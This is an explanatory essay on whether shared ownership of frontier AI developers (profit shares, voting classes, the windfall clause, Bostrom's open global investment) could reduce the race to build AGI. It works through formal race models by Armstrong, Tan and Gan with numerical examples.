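# Shared ownership and profit-sharing in frontier AI companies as a way to reduce competition to build AGI

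## What sharing ownership of an AGI developer would mean

Under shared ownership of an AGI developer, states, companies or citizens hold a lasting claim on a company that may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), without building it themselves. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Several authors have proposed shared ownership as a way to reduce the competition to build AGI. They argue that a government has less reason to fund its own project, or to rush that project past its safety checks, if it will share in the gains whoever builds AGI first.

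The argument that shared ownership would reduce competition is hard to evaluate, partly because "ownership" can mean very different things. A saver with ten shares and a government with a veto over new models both have a stake, but only the government can block a model. The effect of a stake also depends on why its holder was racing to build AGI.

### Why companies and states race

A handful of frontier AI developers, the companies and projects that train the most capable models of their time, are competing to build AGI. Some people who work for them would like to go slower. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Aligning a model means getting it to pursue what its makers intend. Axios reported that within days of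 the post, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

Money is the most obvious reason for AI companies to keep competing to build AGI. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had $16.96 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which makes coming second financially risky.

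Governments talk more about military and political position than about revenue. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not, and added, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." A state that leads in AI can expect an advantage in cyberattack and defence, intelligence work and weapons design, and it can expect other states to defer to it. The prospect of power attracts individuals too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things" (Euronews, 2026).

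Fear often accompanies the wish for position, but it is a separate motive. A team with no desire to dominate anybody may still race because it expects a competitor to misuse AGI or build it carelessly. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a number called enmity to represent how bad a team considers a rival's success. Enmity is 0 for a team that does not mind who builds the first AI, and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as an AI disaster.

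Owning a stake in an AGI developer would address some of these motives better than others. A racer who wants income can get it from a share of someone else's profits. A military lead is harder to share, because its value depends on the other side not having it. A government that expects the winner to use AGI against it will not feel much safer for owning 5% of the winner, although large enough dividends would pay for a good deal of defence. It might feel safer with a veto or with its own engineers inside the company, so it matters what a stake includes besides a share of the profits.

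### The parts of a stake

A stake in an AGI developer can include a right to a share of the profits and a right to vote on decisions such as who sits on the board. It can also include access to the technology, for example a licence to use the models or a copy of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In taking a stake, the holder may have to promise the developer that it will not start its own rival project.

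Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI, which began in 2019, show that a company can own part of an AGI developer and share in its revenue while being free to compete with it. The original agreement barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI research of its own and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025). The ban was to run until 2030, as The Decoder reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. But in October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement, whose terms OpenAI (2025) published, that let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The agreement also gave Microsoft about 27% of the restructured company, worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft continued to receive a share of OpenAI's revenue and kept rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Nine days after the signing, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer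 AI unit, announced a new "superintelligence" team. In April 2026 Microsoft set out a further amendment, which made its licence non-exclusive and put a total cap on the revenue share.

Microsoft's claim on more than a quarter of OpenAI and its licence to OpenAI's models did not keep it from starting an independent project once its promise not to do so had ended. This suggests that a right to profits may not be enough to prevent competition, since the promise seems to have been the main restraint. But this is only one case, between two companies that also sell to each other, and Microsoft had ordinary commercial reasons to want models it did not have to license.

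A company can make this kind of promise without any ownership stake behind it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and said it would settle the details case by case. The principles it published in April 2026 do not include this promise, as Euronews noted. Competitors have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can drop by publishing a new document.

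### How profit and votes come apart

Suppose a developer has 1,000 ordinary shares, each with one vote and an equal cut of the profits. The founders keep 100, a foreign government buys 300 and the public buys 600. If the developer pays out $10 billion, the government receives $3 billion and the founders $1 billion. The government also holds 30% of the votes and the founders 10%. Companies can separate profit rights from voting rights by issuing different classes of share.

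If the founders then create one special share that receives no profit but carries 50.1% of all votes, the ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9%. The government's votes fall from 30% to just under 15% of the total, while the founders' rise from 10% to about 55%. The government still receives its $3 billion. If it had bought non-voting shares, it would receive the same amount but have no say.

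Anthropic has a structure of this kind. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote and no economic rights, owned by a company that the seven co-founders control. A single Class T share, also without economic rights, lets an independent trust elect a majority of the board. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each. Class N shares have the same claim on profits as Class A but no votes except where the law requires them. The founders' control comes mainly from the Class F share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder's own shares come to about 3.2% of Class A after the listing but carry only 1.6% of the votes, for the same reason that the government's votes shrank in the example.

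*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anyone offering a rival a share in an AGI developer therefore has to specify which kind of share.

### Who might hold a stake

Rival states matter most to the race because they can fund an independent project on a national scale, but a developer's home government would be least willing to give them votes or model weights. Allied states make easier partners. Some might otherwise pool their money for a project of their own, and a stake could keep them in the shared one. However, a larger alliance around one developer may also alarm those left out.

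An international body could hold a stake on behalf of countries that have no prospect of building AGI. That might be fair, but it would not reduce the number of competitors, since those countries were not competing. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats spreading profits as a goal in itself, in part to keep the gap between leading and lagging nations from widening. Reducing competition is a different aim, and it can require giving shares to different recipients.

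Citizens do not run AGI projects, so paying them a dividend affects the race only if it changes what voters or officials want. Much also depends on whether citizens have a claim to the money or receive it at someone else's discretion. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions direct payments to specific populations as one possible use of the money. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and those populations would have no shares and, on the published terms, no way to require payment.

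Finally, some competing companies already own stakes in their rivals. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google, which builds frontier models, owns roughly 14% of Anthropic under a contract that caps its stake at 15%. Lichtenberg lists Google among the holders of the non-voting Class N shares, so it profits from a rival without getting a vote through those shares.

### Where the idea came from

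The suggestion predates the current race. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues modelled teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety, and found that lower enmity between teams always reduced the danger and that having fewer teams usually did. Their remedies included encouraging teams to merge into "joint projects". They did not work out who would own the merged project or how its members would divide the proceeds.

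Six years later, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), by a group centred on Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A second paper with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed the plan at length. Companies would sign voluntarily but would then be bound by the promise. The amount a company owed would depend on its profits as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates rise in bands, as income tax rates do, and each rate applies only to the profits within its band. The group offered the figures below as an illustration. Its worked example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the group expects gross world product to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

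| Profits as a share of gross world product | Portion of profits in the band to give away | Owed by the company earning $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | band not reached |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits. No company has come near such profits. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, within the band that owes nothing, and O'Keefe and colleagues found only one existing firm, the oil company Saudi Aramco, that had reached the second band. The promise is affordable because the windfall is remote. The 2019 paper estimated the expected present cost of signing at about $649 million, assuming that a company had a 1% chance of earning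 such profits by 2060 and would then owe the same sum every year.

Slowing a race was a minor theme for O'Keefe and colleagues, whose four main reasons for the clause were lost jobs, inequality, social stability and better norms among developers. They raised competition between countries when replying to critics who would rather tax the windfall. Because the clause could pay out across borders, they wrote, it "could diminish adversarial international competition for the benefits of AI". The recipients would get money, but no votes in the company or access to its models. The signatory would keep at least half of every additional dollar, so that it would always gain from earning more and could stay competitive with firms that had not signed. The clause might therefore make losing less harmful for everyone else, but it takes away little of the developer's own reason to win.

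In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argued that if several parties cannot easily share control of one powerful AI system, each has a reason to race so that it can decide how the technology is first used. They therefore proposed "avoiding races by sharing control" as a research objective, to be met by making joint oversight by companies and governments easy and appealing enough to remove much of the pressure to be first. Part of the work is technical, such as designing a system that accepts the beliefs and values of several users as inputs. They also thought sharing control could discourage dangerous decisions, because one group might accept a risk to the whole world for its political agenda, while another group that faced the same risk but did not care about the agenda would have reason to object.

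Critch and Krueger warned that companies that share control may find it hard to stay within antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, and that partners who depend on one another can fail together or persuade each other to make the same mistake. Their objective covers control but not money, and the windfall clause has the opposite gap. Later proposals try to include both. Nick Bostrom's open global investment proposal (2025) would let people and states worldwide buy shares in the company that builds AGI, and Will MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would be a US-led intergovernmental company with votes weighted by investment.

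The public can already buy shares in some companies developing AI. SpaceX, which has an AI division, raised $75 billion in its June 2026 public offering, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's new shareholders have a right to profits, but their votes cannot outweigh the founders'. They get no special access to its models and do not have to promise not to compete in building AGI. A state could buy shares on the same terms and continue its own project. Judging any such arrangement requires asking whether the stake makes an independent project less attractive to its holder, and whose power it increases.

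## How a share of the winnings changes the decision to race

A government or company deciding whether to race to AGI compares what it would get by winning with what it would get by losing. Owning part of its rival makes losing less bad. Three formal models of AI races can be used to quantify this effect by giving the losers a prize share (a fraction of the winner's gains) and calculating how the racers' choices change. The effect of a small share varies between the models. Giving each loser about a sixth of the prize removes a third of the risk in one model but hardly delays the launch of an unsafe system in another.

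### Cutting corners on safety

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team can gain by taking risks. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity.

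Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI developers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same s. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se whenever it wins a race that it would have lost, which comes to εse/μ on average. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and it has made disaster more likely in those races, at a cost of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

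s = μ/(en), so that the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams and μ = 0.5, the risk is 75% at an enmity of 1, 50% at 0.5, and zero at 0.25.

Armstrong and colleagues never divide the prize between the teams, so the next step is an addition to their model and not something they propose. Let two teams that care only about money agree that the loser will receive a fraction σ of the prize and the winner will keep 1 − σ. Enmity is the part of the winner's payoff that the loser misses out on, so

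e = 1 − σ/(1 − σ) = (1 − 2σ)/(1 − σ).

If the loser gets nothing, e is 1. If the loser gets a third of the prize, e is 0.5, and if the loser gets three sevenths, about 43%, e is 0.25. Both teams gain on average from the promise to share, because each is as likely to receive the payment as to make it, and the prize is more likely to survive. Without sharing, each team has an even chance of winning a prize that survives only a quarter of the time, so it can expect an eighth of the prize. With a 43% share for the loser, the prize always survives and each team can expect half of it.

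More teams make the terms much stricter. With five teams and the same μ, the risk disappears only when enmity falls to 0.1, so each of the four losers must receive 19.6% of the prize, compared with 20% under an equal split.

These results also depend heavily on the teams not knowing any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for two other cases, in which each team knows only its own capability or every team knows everyone's. The table applies all three formulas to two teams with μ = 0.5.

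| Loser's share of the prize | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 0.75 | 67% | 81% | 78% |
| 33% | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 43% | 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

Sharing reduces risk least when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take large risks to make up for their weakness. Lower enmity also brings the teams' scores closer together, so a team can still overtake many possible rivals by cutting safety slightly. In this case, a 43% share lowers the risk by only ten percentage points. A laboratory in 2026 probably knows a fair amount about its own capability and something about its rivals', so the column in which the risk falls to zero is the least realistic of the three.

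Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, made a similar conversion for the windfall clause, in which a fraction τ of the prize goes to good causes instead of to the loser. They add a number d, called donation enmity, which measures how much a firm dislikes the money going to those causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). Giving away half the prize halves enmity if firms value the causes as much as their own profits (d = 0), and does nothing if they think the money is wasted (d = 1). They also assume that the prize is "divisible and fungible" and that the pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed.

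Their formulas help answer the practical objection that a front-runner has no reason to share. Suppose all the firms know each other's capability, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of its nearest rival. Without a clause, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and it faces a 60% risk of losing everything. Now suppose that it values the causes fairly well (d = 0.4) and that all the firms pledge 71% of the prize. The leader can then choose complete safety, and its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71 even though it gives most of the prize away. But this works only because the race was dangerous for the leader. A firm so far ahead that it would be completely safe anyway can only lose by signing, unless it values the causes as much as its own profits.

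### Launching too early

A racer can also go wrong by launching a system before it is safe. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which Tan revised in May 2026, studies two players who each decide when the value of AGI has risen far enough to justify deploying it. V is that value, and I is the cost of deploying. The probability that the system is safe is π. If it is not safe, both players suffer a loss of D, whichever of them launched it. S is the share of the value that goes to the follower, the player who did not launch first. The expected payoffs are

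leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player launches as soon as leading is at least as good as following. The term (1 − π)D, the expected loss from catastrophe, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when one sets them equal. That leaves (1 − 2S)πV = I, and the trigger, the value of AGI at which somebody launches, is

V = I/((1 − 2S)π).

D does not appear in this formula, so making the catastrophe ten times worse would not delay the launch. This is because a player that holds back is no safer from a catastrophe that its rival causes. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

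Suppose I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10. With no sharing, the trigger is 2. At a value of 3, launching gives an expected payoff of −4.5 and letting the rival launch gives −5, so the player launches even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 2 to 12, the value at which the leader would break even by launching.

A 20% share for the follower raises the trigger to 3.3. At a value of 3 it is now slightly better to follow (−4.7) than to lead (−4.8), so sharing does buy some delay. However, it buys far less than the situation calls for. A planner who cared about both players would count the catastrophe twice and wait until V reached (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is 22. To find the share that would make the players wait as long, set the two thresholds equal:

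I/((1 − 2S)π) = (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

The π in the denominators cancels, and solving for S gives

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the example S* is 5/11, or about 45%, which is also the share at which the suicide region closes. Small stakes do little because the trigger depends on 1 − 2S and doesn't rise much until that gets close to zero. A share of 10% takes the trigger to 2.5, 30% takes it to 5, and 40% takes it only to 10. S* gets closer to an equal split as the catastrophe gets worse, rising from 25% when D is 1 to 49.5% when D is 100.

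*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) derives how bad the catastrophe must be for a suicide region to exist. By that condition, a 20% share would be enough in this example only if D were below about 0.67, which is less than the cost of deploying. People who worry about AGI have a worse catastrophe in mind. Kapelko also objects that prize-sharing needs an outside enforcer with coercive power, which does not exist between states.

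A modest share is more useful when combined with a penalty that falls only on the launcher. Tan suggests that a regulator could make developers post collateral, which they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without independent safety certification. In Tan's formula, this liability adds to I in the numerator and sharing shrinks the denominator, so their effects multiply. A liability of 5 alone would raise the trigger from 2 to 7, and a 20% share alone would raise it to 3.3. Together they would raise it to 11.7.

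### If rivals can respond to each other

D cancels because the model assumes that the other player launches regardless, so the follower's payoff still includes the full risk of catastrophe. Tan defends this assumption on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. If holding back made the rival hold back too, it would reduce the danger, and the size of the catastrophe would affect the decision again.

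In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can see each other's progress and choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, pausing until safety research catches up is an equilibrium (neither firm could do better by changing its own plan), and racing is not. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Tan's result therefore applies to rivals who cannot influence each other, and it probably understates how well two firms that watch each other could avoid a race.

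*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about states choosing between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. A mutual pause serves each state's own interest if the cost of losing control of the technology is high enough. That threshold depends on the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 widens the range of conditions in which a mutual pause is stable. W plays much the same role as enmity, so if payments alone lowered it to 0.7, the conversion above would put the loser's share at about 23%. This result is more encouraging for a moderate stake than Tan's, but W also includes hostility and military advantage, which payments would not necessarily change.

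Sharing profits does not always address what keeps firms racing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would probably advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and distinguishes two situations. If the danger is small compared with the profit from going further, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. Sharing the profits should help here, because it reduces what a firm gains by continuing. If the danger is large, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does, but it lacks a quick way to find out whether the other has stopped. When firms find out too slowly, racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing, even if they would all rather stop.

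Information about rivals is helpful in *Racing to Ruin* but mostly harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot react, so knowing that a rival is close only makes them take more risks. Firms that can see a rival stop, and can stop in response, can use the information, so a seat on the rival's board might be worth more to them than a dividend.

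### Running faster than the danger justifies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast laboratories choose to go during a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what fraction of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but it delays the payoff and makes the laboratory less likely to win a commercial prize.

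Gan asks how large a reduction in danger a laboratory must get in return before it will accept one more month of delay, and calls this amount the hurdle. For a racing laboratory it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate, which is how much value a payoff loses with each month of delay. κ is the sensitivity of the contest, which determines how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize. Tan uses π for the probability of safety, but in Gan it is the prize as a fraction of everything the laboratories stand to gain, including the value they would have without winning.

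The formula comes from comparing what a laboratory gains by arriving a month earlier with the danger this adds. The gain is r from the shorter wait plus κ(N − 1)π/N from a better chance of winning. A catastrophe would destroy every laboratory's gains, but each laboratory counts only one Nth of the danger its own speed adds, because the rest falls on the others. Its hurdle is therefore N times its gain. A rule that slowed all the laboratories equally would have a hurdle of only r, because a month's delay for everyone changes no laboratory's chance of winning and the laboratories together count all of the danger.

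Gan's main example has three laboratories, with r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. A one-year lead then multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The hurdle is 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of it. The racing laboratories finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the period would last 55 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%. Under a common rule, that probability would be 6%.

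Gan does not consider profit-sharing, but the model can easily include it. If the laboratories share half of the prize equally and the winner takes the other half, a laboratory's expected winnings change from Πp to Πp/2 + Π/(2N), where Π is the value of the prize and p is the laboratory's chance of winning. When the laboratories are level, p is 1/N and both expressions equal Π/N, so sharing leaves expected winnings unchanged. But a head start now improves a laboratory's chance of winning only half as much money, so the hurdle falls to Nr + κ(N − 1)π/2, or 4.5% a month. Halving κ, the contest's sensitivity, would have the same effect because it gives the same first-order condition, the equation that determines how fast the laboratories go.

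Gan calculates that halving κ lengthens the takeoff period to 29 months and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. With three laboratories, pooling half the prize gives each loser a sixth of it. In Tan's example, a share of that size would raise the trigger from 2 to 3, against a social optimum of 22. The effect is larger in Gan's model because laboratories can trade a little speed for a little safety, and each takes some of the danger into account when it does so, whereas Tan's players choose between launching and letting a rival launch, and the danger is the same either way.

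Persuading one of the three laboratories to leave the race would achieve nearly as much as the pool. With two laboratories, Gan's probability of catastrophe is 53%. A stake could include prompt access to the technology as well as money. This would be a step towards all the laboratories publishing their capability findings immediately. If they did, none could get ahead, each would bear the full danger added by its own research, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. However, Gan notes that late or partial releases would bring back some of the competition.

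These percentages need considerable caution. Gan chose κ = 0.075 rather than measuring it, because that value makes the laboratories devote half of their computing power to capability research, a split Gan assumes at the start. The finding that the contest matters so much follows largely from that assumption and the 75% probability of catastrophe, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

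Sharing looks less effective if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Removing the contest then lowers that probability to about 10%, compared with roughly 4% under a common rule. This closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from 91% in the main example. Even 69% is generous, because it assumes the contest is removed first. If the laboratories already counted all of the danger they caused, removing the contest would close only the last 20% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 44% of the gap, so the larger problem at this level of danger is that each laboratory ignores the harm it does to the others. If the probability at full speed were below about 12%, the laboratories would race at least as fast as Gan assumes even with no prize to compete for.

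### When only one side owns a stake

The calculations so far assume that the loser gets a share of the winner's profits, whichever side wins, but most real stakes are one-sided. A state that buys 20% of a foreign developer collects a fifth of the profits if the developer wins, but the developer gets nothing if the state's own project wins.

Adapting Tan's payoffs to a one-way stake gives the state πV if it launches first and SπV if the developer does. The catastrophe term cancels as before, and the state's trigger becomes I/((1 − S)π). The developer's trigger is the same, because the developer keeps (1 − S)πV if it wins and nothing if it loses. With I at 1 and π at 0.5, a one-way stake of 20% raises the trigger from 2 to 2.5, whereas mutual stakes would raise it to 3.3. Reaching the social optimum of 22 would take a one-way stake of 91%, which would be close to the state buying the company.

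In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a one-way stake has no direct effect on the seller. The seller has less to win, but it still gets nothing if its rival succeeds, so its enmity remains at 1. Only the buyer has a new reason to be careful. The calculation leaves out the price of the stake. A developer that sells a fifth of its shares has more money for chips, which could bring the launch closer.

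### What money cannot replace

A stake can divide profits but not a military lead. Suppose that half of the prize is strategic position and the other half is money. If the two sides split the money equally, the winner still keeps all of the position, so it has three quarters of the prize and the loser has one quarter. The loser gets two thirds less than the winner, so enmity is still two thirds. With two teams, μ at 0.5 and nobody aware of their capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 75% to 62.5%. In Tan's example, the trigger rises to 4.

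By the same arithmetic, splitting the money equally would remove the risk in Armstrong's example only if money made up at least 86% of the prize, and would reach the social optimum in Tan's example only if it made up 91%. Money may make up that much of the prize for two companies, but the US Treasury Secretary's remark about China suggests that the American government does not think it does in its own race.

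The loser could in principle take more than half of the money to make up for its weaker position. In the example, the two sides would end up equally well off if the loser took all of it. But the winning state would then have to hand over every dollar AGI earned, despite holding a decisive advantage over the recipient. The loser would also have to accept money as adequate compensation for subordination, and a government that fears for its survival may refuse any amount.

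Some evidence suggests that people dislike falling behind for reasons a payment might not address. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants compete in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps, paid more immediately and added to their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Raising it from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe option. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead.

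Fernández Domingos and Han did not vary how the players divided the prize, so their experiment did not test profit-sharing. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, while in the three models the danger falls on everyone, and the findings about opponents and position come from exploratory analysis. Still, people who respond more to their rank than to a large change in their own risk may also respond less to a stake in the winnings than the models assume.

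### Distrust of the rival's safety

In the cases so far, both sides agree on how dangerous AGI is, whoever builds it. Many developers think the danger depends on who builds it. Tan cites Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as heads of AI companies who have justified moving fast by saying that somebody worse would otherwise build it first.

A player with this belief has an extra reason to launch, which Tan calls the saviour premium. Let π_self be the probability that the player's own system would be safe, and π_rival the probability it assigns to the rival's. The expected losses from catastrophe no longer cancel, because the player thinks a catastrophe is less likely if it launches first. With no sharing, its trigger falls to

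(I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self.

The premium, D(π_self − π_rival), grows with D, so those who most fear a catastrophe have the strongest reason to rush, provided they trust themselves more than the other side. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster could speed up the racers, although many people hope it would make them more cautious.

A little distrust is enough to produce this result. With I at 1, D at 10 and π_self at 0.5, thinking that its rival is five percentage points less safe halves a player's trigger to 1. If the player thinks the rival is ten points less safe, the premium equals the whole cost of deploying and the trigger falls to zero, so the player will launch as soon as AGI is worth anything. An equal split of the prize still leaves the trigger at zero. The rival would have to hand over more than about 56% of its winnings before the player preferred to wait.

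A right to share in a rival's profits cannot correct the holder's belief that the rival is careless. That belief might change if the holder could see the rival's safety tests, or had enough votes to stop the launch of a system that failed them.

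## Open global investment: selling shares to the world, rivals included

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, has proposed letting rivals buy shares that carry both profits and votes. Under open global investment (OGI), one or more companies build AGI, and people and governments anywhere can buy shares in them. Their home government regulates them but promises not to seize them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (version 1.11, August 2025), Bostrom describes this as roughly the existing system with some improvements. He intends it for the years before superintelligence and offers it, without strong conviction, as an option to compare with a national project or an international laboratory.

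### How AGI Corp would work

Bostrom's main example is a single American company called AGI Corp, whose shares trade on a stock exchange. If the company has to go public first, the offering spreads its shares widely. Private investors around the world and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) buy them. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit humanity also hold a significant portion.

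AGI Corp might have three classes of share, all with a right to profits. A Class A share would have one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders might receive Class C shares. AGI Corp would encourage foreign governments and their citizens to invest, including those of rival powers, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. At the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic passed when its shares began trading, a 20% stake would cost about $400 billion.

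The vote numbers are only illustrative, but they show how little say a rival might get. Suppose AGI Corp has 1,000 shares. The founders hold ten Class C shares, and everyone else holds Class A shares. A country with 200 shares receives 20% of the profits but has 1.8% of the votes. If it accepts the framework and holds 200 Class B shares instead, it has about 16% of the votes. In both cases, the founders own 1% of the shares and keep a large majority of the votes.

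The United States would still regulate AGI Corp. It could block an unsafe product, halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards, and vet technical staff. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell, and various legal and physical mechanisms would deter it from breaking those promises.

Bostrom calls this a dual veto because a project needs the approval of both the company and the host government. A foreign government that owns shares has no veto of its own. Its shares let it vote, but it could regulate AI products sold in its own territory and lobby Washington without owning any. A 20% stake would therefore do little to reassure a government that fears a careless launch, unless enough other shareholders shared its fear and the founders did not control the vote.

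### One company or several

AGI Corp is an example of OGI-1, the version with one leading company. Two of its provisions do not apply in OGI-N, the version with several. First, governments help AGI Corp get far ahead through subsidies, tax breaks and rules that hold back its competitors, for example by restricting their access to advanced chips. Second, AGI Corp can buy its competitors and merge them into its own project, and the US government could agree not to enforce antitrust law against it. The rest of the plan can apply equally to one company or several. Bostrom does not choose between the versions.

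OGI-1 would end most of the competition among American companies, so the leader could pause at a dangerous level of capability while its safety researchers caught up. Under OGI-N, if one company held back a harmful product, a competitor might release it. Selling shares abroad could still soften the rivalry between countries, but the companies would have much the same reasons to race each other as they do now.

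The world has moved towards OGI-N since Bostrom wrote. In June 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all private. Bostrom thought the cost of complying with stock-market rules, perhaps $100 million a year, was trivial for them. He expected them to worry more about revealing secrets to competitors, facing lawsuits and activist investors, and diluting the founders' control. Anthropic has since gone public, but its founders are still in control, so votes are not distributed as widely as Bostrom wanted.

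### Why a rival might race less

In Bostrom's account of the race, a state such as China has reason to build its own AGI if it expects the US government to restrict foreign sales of the best systems. The US might do so because AGI would have military uses, and because even purely economic growth would eventually change the balance of military power.

Shares in AGI Corp would give that state, and members of its elite who had invested personally, a better chance of sharing in the economic gains and some say in which products the company developed. They would not guarantee the state's strategic position. Bostrom concludes that the state would have less incentive to run an independent project than if the US government or a privately held company built AGI.

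Bostrom limits this modest claim further. He accepts that rivals might continue their own projects even if they had invested heavily and were reasonably confident that the United States would respect their property. He writes that the participation now on offer is "certainly not enough to make U.S. rivals abandon their own AGI efforts". It might slightly reduce the urgency or scale of those efforts.

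Similarly, in the previous section's adaptation of Tan's model, a one-way stake of 20%, Bostrom's suggested limit, delayed a launch only slightly.

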